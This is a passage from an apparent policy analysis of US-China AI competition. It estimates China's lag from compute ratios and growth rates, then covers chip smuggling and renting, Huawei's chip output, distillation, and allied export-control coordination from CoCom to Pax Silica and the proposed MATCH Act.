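Suppose that each country's compute grows by a factor *g* every year and that the leader always has *r* times as much as the follower. The follower reaches the leader's present level after *t* years, where

*g*^*t* = *r*, or *t* = ln *r* / ln *g*.

This has the same form as the earlier formula for training costs, with growing compute in place of falling costs. If *r* is 5 and *g* is 4, the lag is 1.16 years, or about 14 months. If new controls then halve the follower's compute, the ratio rises to 10 and the lag to 20 months. The controls add these six months only once. A year later the follower is still 20 months behind, because both countries' compute has grown fourfold.

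Current growth is slower than that. Epoch AI calculated in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 3.3 times a year for the world's total capacity since 2022, a period that includes a surge in 2023. When growth is slower, the same ratio means a longer lead in months, because the follower takes longer to reach the leader's current level.

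| Yearly growth in compute | Lag if the leader has 5 times as much | Lag at 7 times | Lag at 10 times | Added by halving the follower's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 14 months | 17 months | 20 months | 6 months |
| 3.3 times | 16 months | 20 months | 23 months | 7 months |
| 2.5 times | 21 months | 25 months | 30 months | 9 months |

With a ratio of seven and the current growth rate, China should be about two years behind, but the measured lag is less than a third of that.

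Better methods explain part of the difference. If each year they triple what a given amount of compute can achieve (an illustrative figure), effective compute grows 7.5-fold a year, and the lag falls to just under a year. China can also concentrate its chips on a few models, which shortens the lag further, although poorer chips and software lengthen it. The formula leaves out copying, and the national totals it uses leave out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

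The formula also implies that a lead would keep growing only if controls slowed the growth of China's compute year after year. If American compute grew 2.5-fold a year and China's only doubled, the ratio of American to Chinese compute would rise by a quarter annually, and China's lag would lengthen by nearly four months every year.

### Smuggled, rented and stockpiled chips

Smuggling has supplied perhaps a third of China's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that the total smuggled through 2025 was 660,000 H100-equivalents, about as much compute as the American company xAI had at the time. The 90 percent range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, and at the top of that range smuggled chips would make up most of China's AI compute.

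Epoch estimated this figure in two ways. It first added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases to get about 530,000. In the largest case, prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. In another, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Separately, Epoch multiplied the number of sellers on the Chinese black market by the amount each one sells, which gave about 700,000.

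That agreement is reassuring, but the first method depends on a guess that authorities and journalists detect about a quarter of smuggling, which Epoch AI based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Trade records offer a rough check. According to Epoch, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

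Smuggling also tripled between 2024 and 2025, from about 160,000 H100-equivalents to 480,000. If smuggled chips supplied a third of China's compute, the American advantage would be one and a half times as large without them. At the current growth rate, that difference equals about five months of lag.

Renting is harder to measure, and Epoch's smuggling estimate excludes it. Some evidence comes from companies' reactions to the November 2026 rule on data centres abroad. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that the company expects the interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all access to computing overseas. If a model's development time depended only on compute, this would mean about half of Moonshot's compute is abroad. Data centres in Asia have begun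 looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. The hourly price of renting an Nvidia B300 chip fell 7 percent between the end of October and late November, but a fall that small could have other causes.

Stockpiles delay the effect of an export control but do not prevent it. Before the United States restricted high-bandwidth memory in December 2024, Chinese firms had bought more than ten million stacks of it, enough for one to two million of Huawei's Ascend AI chips. Epoch AI expects this supply to run out in 2026. Huawei also obtained processors from TSMC in Taiwan. The historian Chris Miller writes in *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that a shell company illegally procured more than two million chips for Huawei until 2024. China's chip output in 2025 and 2026 is therefore weak evidence of what it can make once the memory control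 takes full effect.

Legal purchases gave China less computing power than one might expect from the number of chips. Miller says China imported around a million of Nvidia's downgraded chips in 2024. But Epoch calculates that all the H20s China bought before the April 2025 ban, for almost $18 billion, had only as much computing power as about 220,000 H100s.

### Doing more with less, and learning from American models

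China's developers have become good at saving compute. The Business Times reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.4, released in November 2026, has 750 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. Z.ai says a new design lets the model match others with two to three trillion. American developers find such savings too. Stanford's report cites OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an American model that rivals Grok 4 on several tests with nearly 90 times fewer parameters.

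Efficiency gains shorten the lead, measured in months, but do not cancel an advantage in compute. If both countries know a method that halves the compute needed for training, each can do twice as much training with the same chips, and the country with seven times the chips still has seven times the capacity. The follower gains an advantage only if its methods are better than the leader's, or if extra compute stops producing much improvement. Chinese companies publish many of their methods along with their models, so Americans can use those methods too.

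Learning from another company's model is different, because the follower benefits from compute it does not own. In a technique called distillation, a company collects a strong model's answers and trains a weaker model on them. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, corporate disclosures and other documents, and found that Chinese organisations are using American models' output in increasingly sophisticated ways. If the lag depends on how quickly a company can collect and use such answers, it may stay at a few months even if the gap in compute grows.

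A company that learns mainly by distillation, however, has no obvious way to overtake the model it copies, and it needs access to that model. OpenAI and Anthropic have been making distillation harder. A source told The Business Times that Z.ai missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5, a model of roughly three trillion parameters, partly because of these safeguards. The Decoder suggests that distillation may also explain why Kimi K3 does much worse on cyber tests than expected from its other scores.

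In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate China's "homegrown capabilities", which come from its own chips, talent and data, from those it derives from the United States through smuggling, distillation, espionage and similar means. They want to know how quickly China would catch up if American companies slowed down. The more China's progress depends on American models, the more an American slowdown would slow China too. A seven-month lag could therefore hide a much larger gap in what China can do alone.

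### What Huawei and SMIC can make

If China could make enough chips itself, the leaks would no longer matter. Forecasts of its output have been inaccurate. In 2025, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress that Huawei would make only 200,000 AI chips that year, but Epoch AI estimates that it made 800,000, many of them with Taiwanese processors and South Korean memory.

Foreign parts remain important in 2026. Epoch based its estimate of 1.5 million chips on the supply of memory, the scarcest component. Half the chips use a slower, simpler kind of memory that Chinese firms can make in quantity. About 510,000 depend on stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory. Only about 240,000 combine a Huawei processor with Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Epoch estimates that if Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

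The processors are weak as well. Huawei's most powerful chip has roughly half the computing speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. SMIC, which makes Huawei's chip, fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as TSMC can fit with the process it uses for Nvidia's newest chips. SMIC has no EUV machines, and Epoch expects TSMC to keep that advantage through 2030. Huawei compensates by linking more chips together, but its largest systems pass data between distant chips less evenly than Nvidia's do, which can leave processors waiting for data.

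Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, holds 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The estimate is based on satellite images, company statements and a model of the site's cooling equipment.

Epoch forecasts that the hardware gap will widen until 2028 if Huawei has to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Nvidia's annual output would grow from 23 million H100-equivalents to nearly 100 million, while Huawei's would grow much more slowly. Huawei reaches 880,000 in 2026 with the help of foreign memory and simpler Chinese memory, and would make only about a million in 2028. The gap could narrow after that. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Huawei's output would grow about fourfold a year from 2028, faster than the world market is growing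 now, and reach 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That would still be less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

The gap widens in this forecast because Huawei no longer has high-bandwidth memory from other sources, even though China's own production grows quickly. If Epoch counts only the chips that Chinese memory production can support in both years, Nvidia's advantage in computing power shrinks from about 200 times in 2026 to 100 times in 2028. Its advantage in total memory speed, which matters most for running models, shrinks from 71 times to 32.

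Chinese firms held 41 percent of their home market in 2025, which makes China look more self-sufficient than the preceding evidence suggests. Eye on China's *Where Are They Now* puts their 2020 share below 10 percent. Huawei has since overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of new AI compute, but Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* attributes this to the pause in Nvidia's exports.

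Chinese developers have had mixed results with domestic chips. DeepSeek could not complete a training run for its R2 model on Huawei's chips, even with Huawei's engineers on site, so it went back to Nvidia. More recently, the delivery company Meituan reported training a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips, a claim examined in Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*. If other companies can repeat this, software will be less of an obstacle than it was for DeepSeek, though the shortage of chips will remain.

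### Did the controls cause the shortage?

Miller argues that export controls did widen the lead, and that restrictions on chipmaking machines mattered most. SMIC was due to receive its first EUV machine in 2019, but the Dutch government blocked the sale under American pressure. Miller thinks that with that machine and the others it would probably have bought, SMIC would have become the world's second-largest maker of advanced AI chips, behind TSMC. He points to older kinds of chips, for which China can buy the machines freely and where Chinese expansion has made it less profitable for Western firms to invest.

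This is the best comparison available, because the same government subsidised both industries but only one had free access to machines. Advanced chips are also much harder to make, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of restricting access. The most important restriction in Miller's account was Dutch, so its effect cannot be credited to American law alone.

Miller is far less favourable to the controls when he turns to models, concluding in July 2025 that they had "not seriously slowed improvements in Chinese model quality". He saw more effect on China's ability to serve users. DeepSeek had to restrict access to its service after R1 became popular, presumably because it lacked chips, and Huawei had almost no AI business abroad. Newer figures fit this view. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI,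 although low prices and free models probably explain some of the gap.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chips may no longer be the right thing to control because smuggling makes the controls hard to enforce, developers increasingly improve models through better algorithms, and countries will benefit more from spreading AI through their economies than from having the largest models. The evidence at least partly supports the claim about smuggling. For the claim about algorithms, the paper cites DeepSeek as an example but doesn't estimate how quickly efficiency is improving or whether China is improving faster than the United States. Spreading AI also requires chips because, as RAND points out, serving many users takes them too. Moonshot's fear of losing its rented chips also suggests that hardware still limits at least one of China's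 best developers.

Chatham House would keep controls and add limits on access to models and cloud computing, which allies would apply together. The United States has since taken a step in that direction on its own with the rule on data centres.

Other critics argue that the controls backfired. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* says they bought time but also promoted Chinese self-reliance, and CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* argues that China responded by increasing its subsidies. FDD's *Why Export Controls Work* (2025) replies that self-reliance was Communist Party doctrine before the controls existed.

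That reply is correct about the government, but Chinese companies did not necessarily share its preference. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep choosing Western chips for training whenever they can get them. By taking those chips away, Washington sent customers to Huawei that Beijing had struggled to win for it. Those customers find faults in Huawei's software and help fix them. The controls may therefore have accelerated China's progress in software and chip design while slowing its progress in manufacturing.

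Beijing has also caused some of the present shortage. Lutnick said in April 2026 that Nvidia had not sold any H200s to China because the Chinese government would not let companies buy them. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* considers a case in which the United States exports three million H200s in a year, which is more compute than the paper projects China will produce in any year until 2028 or 2029. China had roughly two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and an H200 has about the same computing power as an H100. The sales would have multiplied that stock by about 2.5, which equals a year of lag at the current growth rate.

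### Evidence that could decide between the two views

Nobody can observe a China that never faced the controls, but some findings would make one view more likely than the other.

If export controls cause the shortage, China's output should depend on the parts and machines that the controls restrict. So far it does. The supply of high-bandwidth memory limits how many chips Huawei can make, and the lack of EUV machines limits how good those chips are. The case for the controls' effect would weaken if Chinese firms had plenty of both and still produced little, or if they could not use the chips they already had. Miller notes media reports that up to 80 percent of China's AI chips may sit unused, often in data centres that state-owned firms run badly. If that figure is roughly right, China is short of well-managed compute as well as chips.

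Testing whether the controls hastened self-sufficiency requires counting only chips whose processors and memory both come from China, and comparing growth in their output with the trend before October 2022. Output far above Epoch's forecast of about a million H100-equivalents in 2028 would support the critics. Even then, China might have made still more chips if it had had free access to foreign chipmaking machines, so faster progress after 2022 would not prove that the controls had failed.

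The best test of whether compute still drives progress in models began in November 2026, when Chinese developers faced tighter limits on rented chips and better defences against distillation at about the same time. Comparing companies could help separate the two effects. If companies that relied on data centres abroad fall behind while those with enough chips at home keep pace, compute is the likely cause. If companies fall behind regardless of how many chips they have, distillation probably mattered more. If none falls behind, Chatham House's emphasis on better algorithms will look much stronger.

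The effects of the new restrictions will take time to appear because new models take months to train. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says the lag could reach nine months. That is longer than the average since 2023 but well within the range of four to 14 months, so a lag that long would have to persist through several releases before anyone could attribute it to the restrictions.

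## Allied controls by agreement

The hardware China most lacks, EUV machines and high-bandwidth memory, comes mainly from the Netherlands and South Korea. Under allied controls, supplier countries' governments restrict these sales themselves instead of relying on American law, so that a buyer refused in one country cannot order the same hardware from another.

### Why one supplier's ban can fail

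When American toolmakers had to stop supplying advanced Chinese fabs in October 2022, Dutch and Japanese companies kept supplying them. The Diplomat's *Why US Semiconductor Export Controls Backfire* compares such a ban to "damming half the river". How much foreign suppliers can replace depends on the machine. Only ASML makes EUV machines, so no other company can backfill them. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* finds that American companies are the only or the dominant suppliers of several kinds of tool for depositing films, etching them and checking the result, so an American ban does considerable damage there even without allied support. A ban by the United States alone is weakest for DUV machines, whose main makers are Dutch and Japanese.

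A simple game shows when two suppliers can sustain a joint ban. Suppose two countries make the same machine and the rival can get all it needs from either. Let *S* be what each country gains in security if both refuse to sell, *c* the sales each loses by refusing, and *b* the gain from selling while the other refuses. Both countries get zero if both sell. The table lists country A's payoff first.

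| | B restricts | B sells |
|---|---|---|
| A restricts | *S* − *c*, *S* − *c* | −*c*, *b* |
| A sells | *b*, −*c* | 0, 0 |

If B restricts, A gets *S* − *c* by restricting too, or *b* by selling. Mutual restraint is stable, meaning that neither country gains by breaking it, only if *S* − *c* ≥ *b*.

If *S* = 10, *c* = 4 and *b* = 3, joint restraint is worth 6 to each country and selling alone is worth 3, so the ban holds. Both countries selling is also stable, because a country that restricts alone loses 4 and gets no security in return. Two governments that would both prefer the ban can therefore go on selling for years because neither trusts the other to stop.

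If *b* rises to 8, perhaps because the rival will pay a high price to the last seller, selling alone yields 8 and restraint only 6. The ban then collapses, although both countries would be better off with it. A penalty of at least 2 on selling alone would restore the ban by cutting the gain to 6 or less. The United States could threaten such a penalty, but a payment of 2 to each country that restricts would work equally well.

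The size of *b* also determines whether a country should go first. If *b* is 3 and A visibly restricts its sales, B does best by restricting its own, so going first solves the problem of trust. If *b* is 8 and A goes first, B does best by continuing to sell, which gains B 8 and leaves A with a loss of 4.

Restraint is easier because suppliers sell machines every year. Suppose *b* is 8, there is no penalty, and a single breach ends the ban for good. Breaking the ban brings in 8 once and nothing afterwards, while keeping it brings in 6 a year. If a country values each year's payoff at a fraction *d* of the previous year's, restraint is worth 6/(1 − *d*) in total, which is at least 8 whenever *d* is at least a quarter. Most governments are more patient than that. But this only works if each country can quickly find out what the other has sold.

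### CoCom

From 1949 to 1994 the United States and its allies kept technology from the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, known as CoCom. Its members were the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan, and it had seventeen members by 1989. In *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Texas National Security Review, 2025), Lind and Mastanduno call it a "gentlemen's agreement" that never became a treaty, because some governments wanted to play down their discrimination against Soviet trade. Delegates met regularly in Paris to negotiate lists of banned technologies, and their decisions applied to every member at the same time. A member that wanted to sell something on the list had to ask for an exception and show that the item no longer mattered militarily or was unlikely to reach the armed forces.

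Estimates of how much time the embargo gained are poor. Philip Hanson, who studied Soviet use of Western technology, concluded only that it was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military power. Maurice Mountain, who had run the Pentagon's export control effort, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics contributed to an American lead of two to five years. The Pentagon later calculated that Soviet spying and smuggling had cut the lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years a decade later. The two estimates for the 1970s are hard to reconcile, and both come from a department with an interest in strict controls. Lind and Mastanduno attribute the lead mostly to the Soviet economy, whose factory managers had quotas to meet and little reason to risk production on a new method.

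The Soviet Union still obtained a great deal of restricted technology despite CoCom's controls. By the early 1980s, about a thousand KGB agents around the world were working on stealing technology, a hundred of them from the embassy in Tokyo. CoCom's members also approved thousands of exceptions a year during the détente of the 1970s. The Nixon administration let an American company sell the Soviets machines for grinding precision ball bearings, which probably helped them make their missiles more accurate.

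The most notorious leak closely followed the logic of the game. Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, had turned down Soviet requests for computer-controlled milling machines, but changed its mind after learning that French firms were selling similar ones in breach of the rules. By then, refusing to sell lost it business and protected nobody. Together with Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned company, it supplied machines that a Leningrad shipyard used to make much quieter submarine propellers. American analysts discovered this in 1987. One of the French government's excuses was that CoCom "did not work very well".

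CoCom nevertheless lasted 45 years, and the game may explain why. Its members were military allies against the Soviet Union and had lived through repeated crises over Berlin and Cuba, so they put a high value on *S*. Trade with the Soviet bloc was never more than 10 percent of their total trade, which kept *c* and *b* low. The committee worked best in the 1960s, when it settled on a narrow list of militarily important goods. The United States later pushed to control manufacturing know-how as well as finished products. In the 1980s the Pentagon insisted on restricting personal computers, which added to *c* but did almost nothing for *S* because anybody could buy them in a shop.

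Lind and Mastanduno find that one condition is as good now as it was then, since the United States and its allies again hold most of the key technology. The other conditions are worse. The Netherlands and Germany face no direct threat from China, while South Korea and Taiwan fear provoking it. China is also the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Halving *S* to 5 for one of the two suppliers in the first example above would give it 1 from restraint and 3 from selling alone, so it would sell.

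They conclude that controls on China will probably leak more over time and strain American alliances as the list of restricted goods grows. They also reject the new CoCom that export control specialists Kevin Wolf and Emily Weinstein have proposed. A formal body would force countries such as South Korea to take sides publicly, and some would refuse. Washington would also be tempted to use it for other purposes, such as punishing human rights abuses.

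The argument is convincing for a long list of goods that many countries make, but much less so for EUV machines, because ASML has no competitor for its best product, while Toshiba had French ones. Lind and Mastanduno's own evidence also shows a drawback of their advice against a formal body. They blame the lack of common decisions for the gap between American and allied rules in 2023, during which Chinese companies stocked up on machines. CoCom's rules applied to all its members at once and would have left no such gap.

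### Why Wassenaar is too slow

CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, dates from 1996 and has 42 participating countries. They share a list of sensitive goods and exchange information about exports, but each decides for itself whether to approve a sale. No member has to block sales of EUV machines, for example, although they are on the list. The founding document rules out action against "any state or group of states", so the members could not agree on a control aimed at China even if they all wanted one.

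Every member, including Russia, must agree to additions to the list, and members can usually make them only once a year. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* (2025) estimates that adding an item can take up to three years even in favourable conditions. The United States needed to make two major revisions to its own chip controls in their first 26 months. A performance limit that took three years to agree would be based on chips that the industry had already replaced.

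Some governments have tried what officials call "Wassenaar minus one", in which like-minded members coordinate controls on goods missing from the common list. Each member has to impose the controls under its own law, as Japan and the Netherlands did in 2023.

### The gap of 2023

The United States imposed its controls alone on 7 October 2022, although one of its officials told Reuters that they would "lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us". In March 2023 the Dutch and Japanese governments announced that they would introduce their own controls. Japan began enforcing its licence requirement for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July, and the Netherlands followed in September. Chinese companies therefore had about nine months after the American rule to buy from Japan and nearly eleven to buy from the Netherlands, and for the last four to six months they knew that restrictions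 were coming.

Chinese firms used the time to buy more equipment. CSIS cites a Financial Times analysis of Chinese customs data showing that China imported $5 billion worth of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023, up 72 percent from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022. Most of the machines came from the Netherlands and Japan. The Diplomat reports that Huawei and SMIC now use equipment from this period to make the kind of chips that Washington had wanted to keep China from making.

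Sales of chipmaking equipment to China stayed high after the allied controls took effect. In October 2025 a committee of the US House of Representatives reported that Chinese chipmakers had bought $38 billion of equipment in 2024 from the five largest toolmakers (ASML, Tokyo Electron and the American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA). According to PYMNTS, that was 66 percent more than in 2022. It made up 39 percent of the five companies' revenue.

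This total is a bad measure of leakage because it includes American sales, and all three countries still allow exports of many tools for making older chips. Sales to restricted Chinese organisations are more telling. The Taipei Times (2025) reports that ASML and Tokyo Electron substantially increased theirs as Washington tightened its rules for American companies. Backfill would produce this pattern, though the companies were free to make sales that their own governments had not forbidden.

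American toolmakers lost sales when the United States imposed controls before its allies, though perhaps not for long. East Asia Forum reported a plunge in equipment sales to China after the October 2022 rule and suggested that Canon and Nikon might try to win back business in lithography. By 2024, however, Applied Materials and ASML each earned 36 percent of their revenue in China, according to Caixin Global's *US house panel urges tighter curbs on chip equipment exports to China* (2025). Tokyo Electron earned 44 percent. Lost trust may do American toolmakers more lasting harm. CSIS's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* finds that the American rules greatly accelerated Chinese efforts to do without any American tools, including those that remain legal to sell.

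### What allied law can reach

Even after Japan and the Netherlands joined, their controls covered less than the American ones, partly because allied governments have fewer legal powers. CSIS compared the laws of the main supplier countries in March 2025.

| Power | United States | Allies |
|---|---|---|
| Require licences for particular goods | Yes | Yes, including goods that Wassenaar does not list |
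| Restrict sales to named companies | Yes, through the Entity List | The EU has to use sanctions law; Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have narrower powers |
| Restrict other goods because of their use | Yes, including use in advanced chipmaking | Mostly limited to weapons of mass destruction and military uses |
| Restrict work by their own citizens | Yes, including work for advanced Chinese fabs | Export control law covers only weapons of mass destruction |
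| Apply a control on advanced chips to all of China | Yes | No, except in part Taiwan |
| Control goods made abroad with their technology | Yes, through the foreign direct product rule | No real equivalent |

These gaps limited the 2023 deal with the Netherlands and Japan. Kevin Wolf, who once ran export controls at the Commerce Department, told a Senate committee that February that the deal would leave Dutch and Japanese citizens free to work for advanced Chinese fabs. He said their governments would not restrict named companies, as the Entity List does, or stop firms from supplying parts to China's own toolmakers. Japan also declined to adopt the American presumption of denial.

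If a country controls only exports from its own territory, companies can avoid the controls by moving production abroad. In 2019, Japan began to require individual licences for exports of certain chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. Japanese companies responded by making the chemicals at subsidiaries in South Korea, which was legal because Japan had nothing like the US foreign direct product rule. A Japanese or Dutch toolmaker might also move production of less complex equipment abroad, though moving production of lithography machines would be far harder.

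The Netherlands and Japan already had the legal powers to impose export controls when the United States did in October 2022. They could have acted the same week if they had wanted to and if Washington had done the preparatory work. When they later acted, the Dutch government used an article of a 2021 EU regulation that lets member states restrict unlisted goods for reasons of public security, and Japan used a 1949 trade law. Some allies also have useful powers outside export control law. South Korea has repeatedly stopped companies from transferring valuable industrial technology to China, and Taiwan restricts its citizens from helping China's chip industry.

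### Pax Silica

The Trump administration's main attempt to organise its technology partners is Pax Silica, which it launched in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI. Kertai (2026), in *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution*, counts seven founding signatories, including Japan and South Korea, and 25 by August 2026. The Netherlands attended the launch but did not sign until June 2026, on the same day as the European Commission. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*, reports that the Dutch trade minister had travelled to Washington mainly to lobby against the MATCH Act.

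Pax Silica's members have promised very little about exports. The *Pax Silica Declaration* mentions cooperation on enforcing "our respective policies to protect sensitive technologies", which leaves each country's existing policies in place. It contains no list of controlled goods and does not name China. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* describes it as a non-binding declaration of intent that introduces no new semiconductor policies.

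Ten countries went somewhat further on 15 November 2026, when they signed the San Francisco Declaration. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) reports that they agreed on a common framework for identifying sensitive technologies, including those that could give a hostile state a military advantage if it stole or illicitly acquired them. They also proposed five working groups on subjects such as supply chains and security. Agreeing on what to protect is a necessary step towards a shared control list, but the signatories have not announced one. They include Japan and South Korea but not the Netherlands, Germany or Taiwan, which are home to ASML, its optics supplier Zeiss and TSMC respectively.

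In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean notes criticism that Pax Silica is unfocused and non-binding but considers it the best placed group of its kind. Its value for export controls would be in getting members to agree on dates and definitions before any of them acts. If a working group could get Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands to start enforcing a rule on the same day as the United States, it would remove the gap that Chinese buyers used in 2023. This would require only advance agreement among a few governments, not a treaty.

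### Agreement or speed

Emily Kilcrease of the Center for a New American Security argued in 2023 that cooperation with the Netherlands and Japan was vital to controlling China's access to advanced chips. Two years later, in *Choking on Export Controls?*, Kilcrease (2025) called the American deal with the two countries a political success. The three governments had agreed in peacetime, outside the established regimes, on controls aimed at a problem specific to China. She credited persistent diplomacy, detailed technical consultation, a clear security justification, and the goodwill the Biden administration had built by working with allies on sanctions against Russia. But she called the deal "a single tactical victory" and noted that Japan and the Netherlands never matched every American control.

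Agreement has advantages besides stopping backfill. ASML cannot escape a Dutch licence requirement by replacing American components, because the requirement does not depend on American content. Chatham House adds that evasion tends to happen in the gaps between national regimes, and consistent rules leave fewer gaps.

Critics reply that negotiation is slow and that a group can only agree on what its least willing member will accept. The delay of 2023 seems to confirm the first complaint, but because it came after the United States had acted, it also shows a drawback of going first. Waiting until all three countries were ready would have closed the gap between their rules, but American tools would have stayed on sale in the meantime. Going first was the better choice for tools that only American companies made well. It gained little for tools with close Dutch or Japanese substitutes, and a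 few more months of talks about those would have done little harm.

The 2023 deal set a minimum, whereas a body like Wassenaar produces nothing if one member objects. The United States kept its stricter rules for its own companies, so weak allied terms did not oblige it to allow more exports of American equipment. But American companies gave up sales that their competitors could still make, so they have a reason to lobby against the controls. Washington has also softened its own rules to keep partners cooperating. Lind and Mastanduno point to the waivers that let TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix send restricted equipment to their factories in China.

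An agreement's survival depends on the allies continuing to think it is worth the cost. Older machines in China account for about a fifth of ASML's expected 2026 revenue, and in Japan the 2023 decision was controversial among politicians and companies that depended on Chinese customers. Park (2026), in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*, argues that the United States should acknowledge these uneven costs and offset them. In the game, such payments make restraint worthwhile. Washington has offered little compensation, and its own conduct has made restraint less attractive. Park notes that disputes within the administration over Nvidia's sales to China cast doubt on the administration's seriousness. An ally that gives up sales of machines gains less security if Washington is willing to sell China chips as powerful as the H200.

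## Pressure on allies

Some allies will not stop their firms from selling what American firms may no longer sell. The United States can accept those sales or press the allies to stop them. In December 2026 Congress was close to passing the MATCH Act, which would give the Netherlands, Japan and other supplier countries 150 days to match American controls on chipmaking machines. After that, Washington would apply American law to their firms whether or not their governments agreed.

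### Persuasion, inducement, threat and override

A government can influence an ally's exports in four ways. It can persuade the ally to restrict them, for example by sharing intelligence about what a Chinese fab is making. It can induce restraint by compensating the ally for lost sales or offering easier access to American chips. It can threaten penalties if the ally keeps selling. It can also override the ally's government, as the United States does when it applies its own law directly to the foreign firm.

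Persuasion, inducement and threats change a government's payoffs in the supplier game, while override makes the company the player in place of its government. ASML has to weigh its Chinese sales against its access to American parts and customers. The Dutch government also has to consider whether another country should set Dutch trade policy, so a company may give in where its government would not.

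Allied controls depend on persuasion and inducement, and persuasion played a large part in the 2023 deal with Japan and the Netherlands. Overriding an ally by applying American rules directly to its companies is a form of unilateral denial. For example, the American chip rule of October 2022 bound TSMC without any new law in Taiwan. Threatening to override an ally falls between these two strategies, since it uses unilateral power to get the ally to adopt controls.

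An agreement with the rival would also need the allies' cooperation. If the United States and China capped their compute, the cap would achieve little unless the countries that make chips and host large data centres respected it. Washington has pressed allies to accept similar limits before. In the mid-1970s it got South Korea to give up a French plant for extracting plutonium, partly by threatening to withhold loans for Korean nuclear power stations. Allies should be easier to persuade to respect a cap than to join an embargo, because they could see that China was accepting limits too.

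### When controls adopted under threat are still multilateral

If the Netherlands adopted controls to avoid American ones, the Dutch controls would legally be allied controls, but how long they lasted would depend on whether the Dutch came to want them for their own reasons.

Allies that adopt export controls under threat can later come to support them. In 1951, when CoCom was new, the US Battle Act threatened to cut off aid to countries that sold strategic goods to the Soviet bloc, although presidents kept granting exceptions. CoCom outlasted that aid by decades because its members themselves feared the Soviet Union. The Dutch ban on selling EUV machines to China also began under American pressure, and the Dutch have kept it. CNAS's *MATCHing Policy to Strategy* (2026) cites the ban as a precedent for the MATCH Act. But ASML had not yet delivered an EUV machine to China when the ban began,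 whereas the act would take away business the company already has.

It matters whether the ally had any say in what the controls cover. Under the MATCH Act, an ally could choose the legal form of its controls, as long as they had "the same practical effect" as the American ones, but it could not choose a shorter list of machines. If an ally later weakened its controls, American officials would have to reimpose American controls within 60 days of finding out. Controls adopted on those terms would be multilateral in form, but they would depend on American power until the ally showed that it would keep them without American pressure. The version of the bill that the House received in April would have tested this, because it expired after five years and any Dutch controls still in place after that would be the Netherlands' own policy.

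### What the MATCH Act would do

The *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act*, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 2 April 2026, combines a ban on certain machines with a ban on supplying certain factories.

The ban on machines covers sales anywhere in China of equipment that China cannot make in high volume at a quality comparable to the market leader's. At a minimum, this includes every DUV immersion machine (the more advanced kind of DUV machine, which prints through a film of water), tools for making the vertical connections in stacked memory, and everything that already needs a licence. CNAS points out that under the rules of early 2026, allied firms could still sell China older lithography machines capable of making AI chips.

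The ban on supplying factories is broader. It applies to China's advanced fabs and to any plant belonging to Huawei, Hua Hong, SMIC or the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, even one that makes simple chips for cars. It also applies to China's own makers of chipmaking tools. These factories could not buy any item subject to American law, including items that other Chinese buyers could get freely. Under a literal reading, a single joint research agreement with Huawei would bring a company's factories under the ban.

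The bill exempts foreign companies' existing fabs in China as long as those companies keep owning and running them. That spares Samsung and SK Hynix, so the bill includes an incentive for South Korea as well as a threat.

The bill would end servicing of machines already in the restricted Chinese factories. Its definition of servicing includes repair, calibration, software updates, training and remote advice. American toolmakers already have to refuse such work in advanced Chinese fabs. ASML and Tokyo Electron do not have to, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, which puts revenue from servicing in China at up to a quarter of a company's income.

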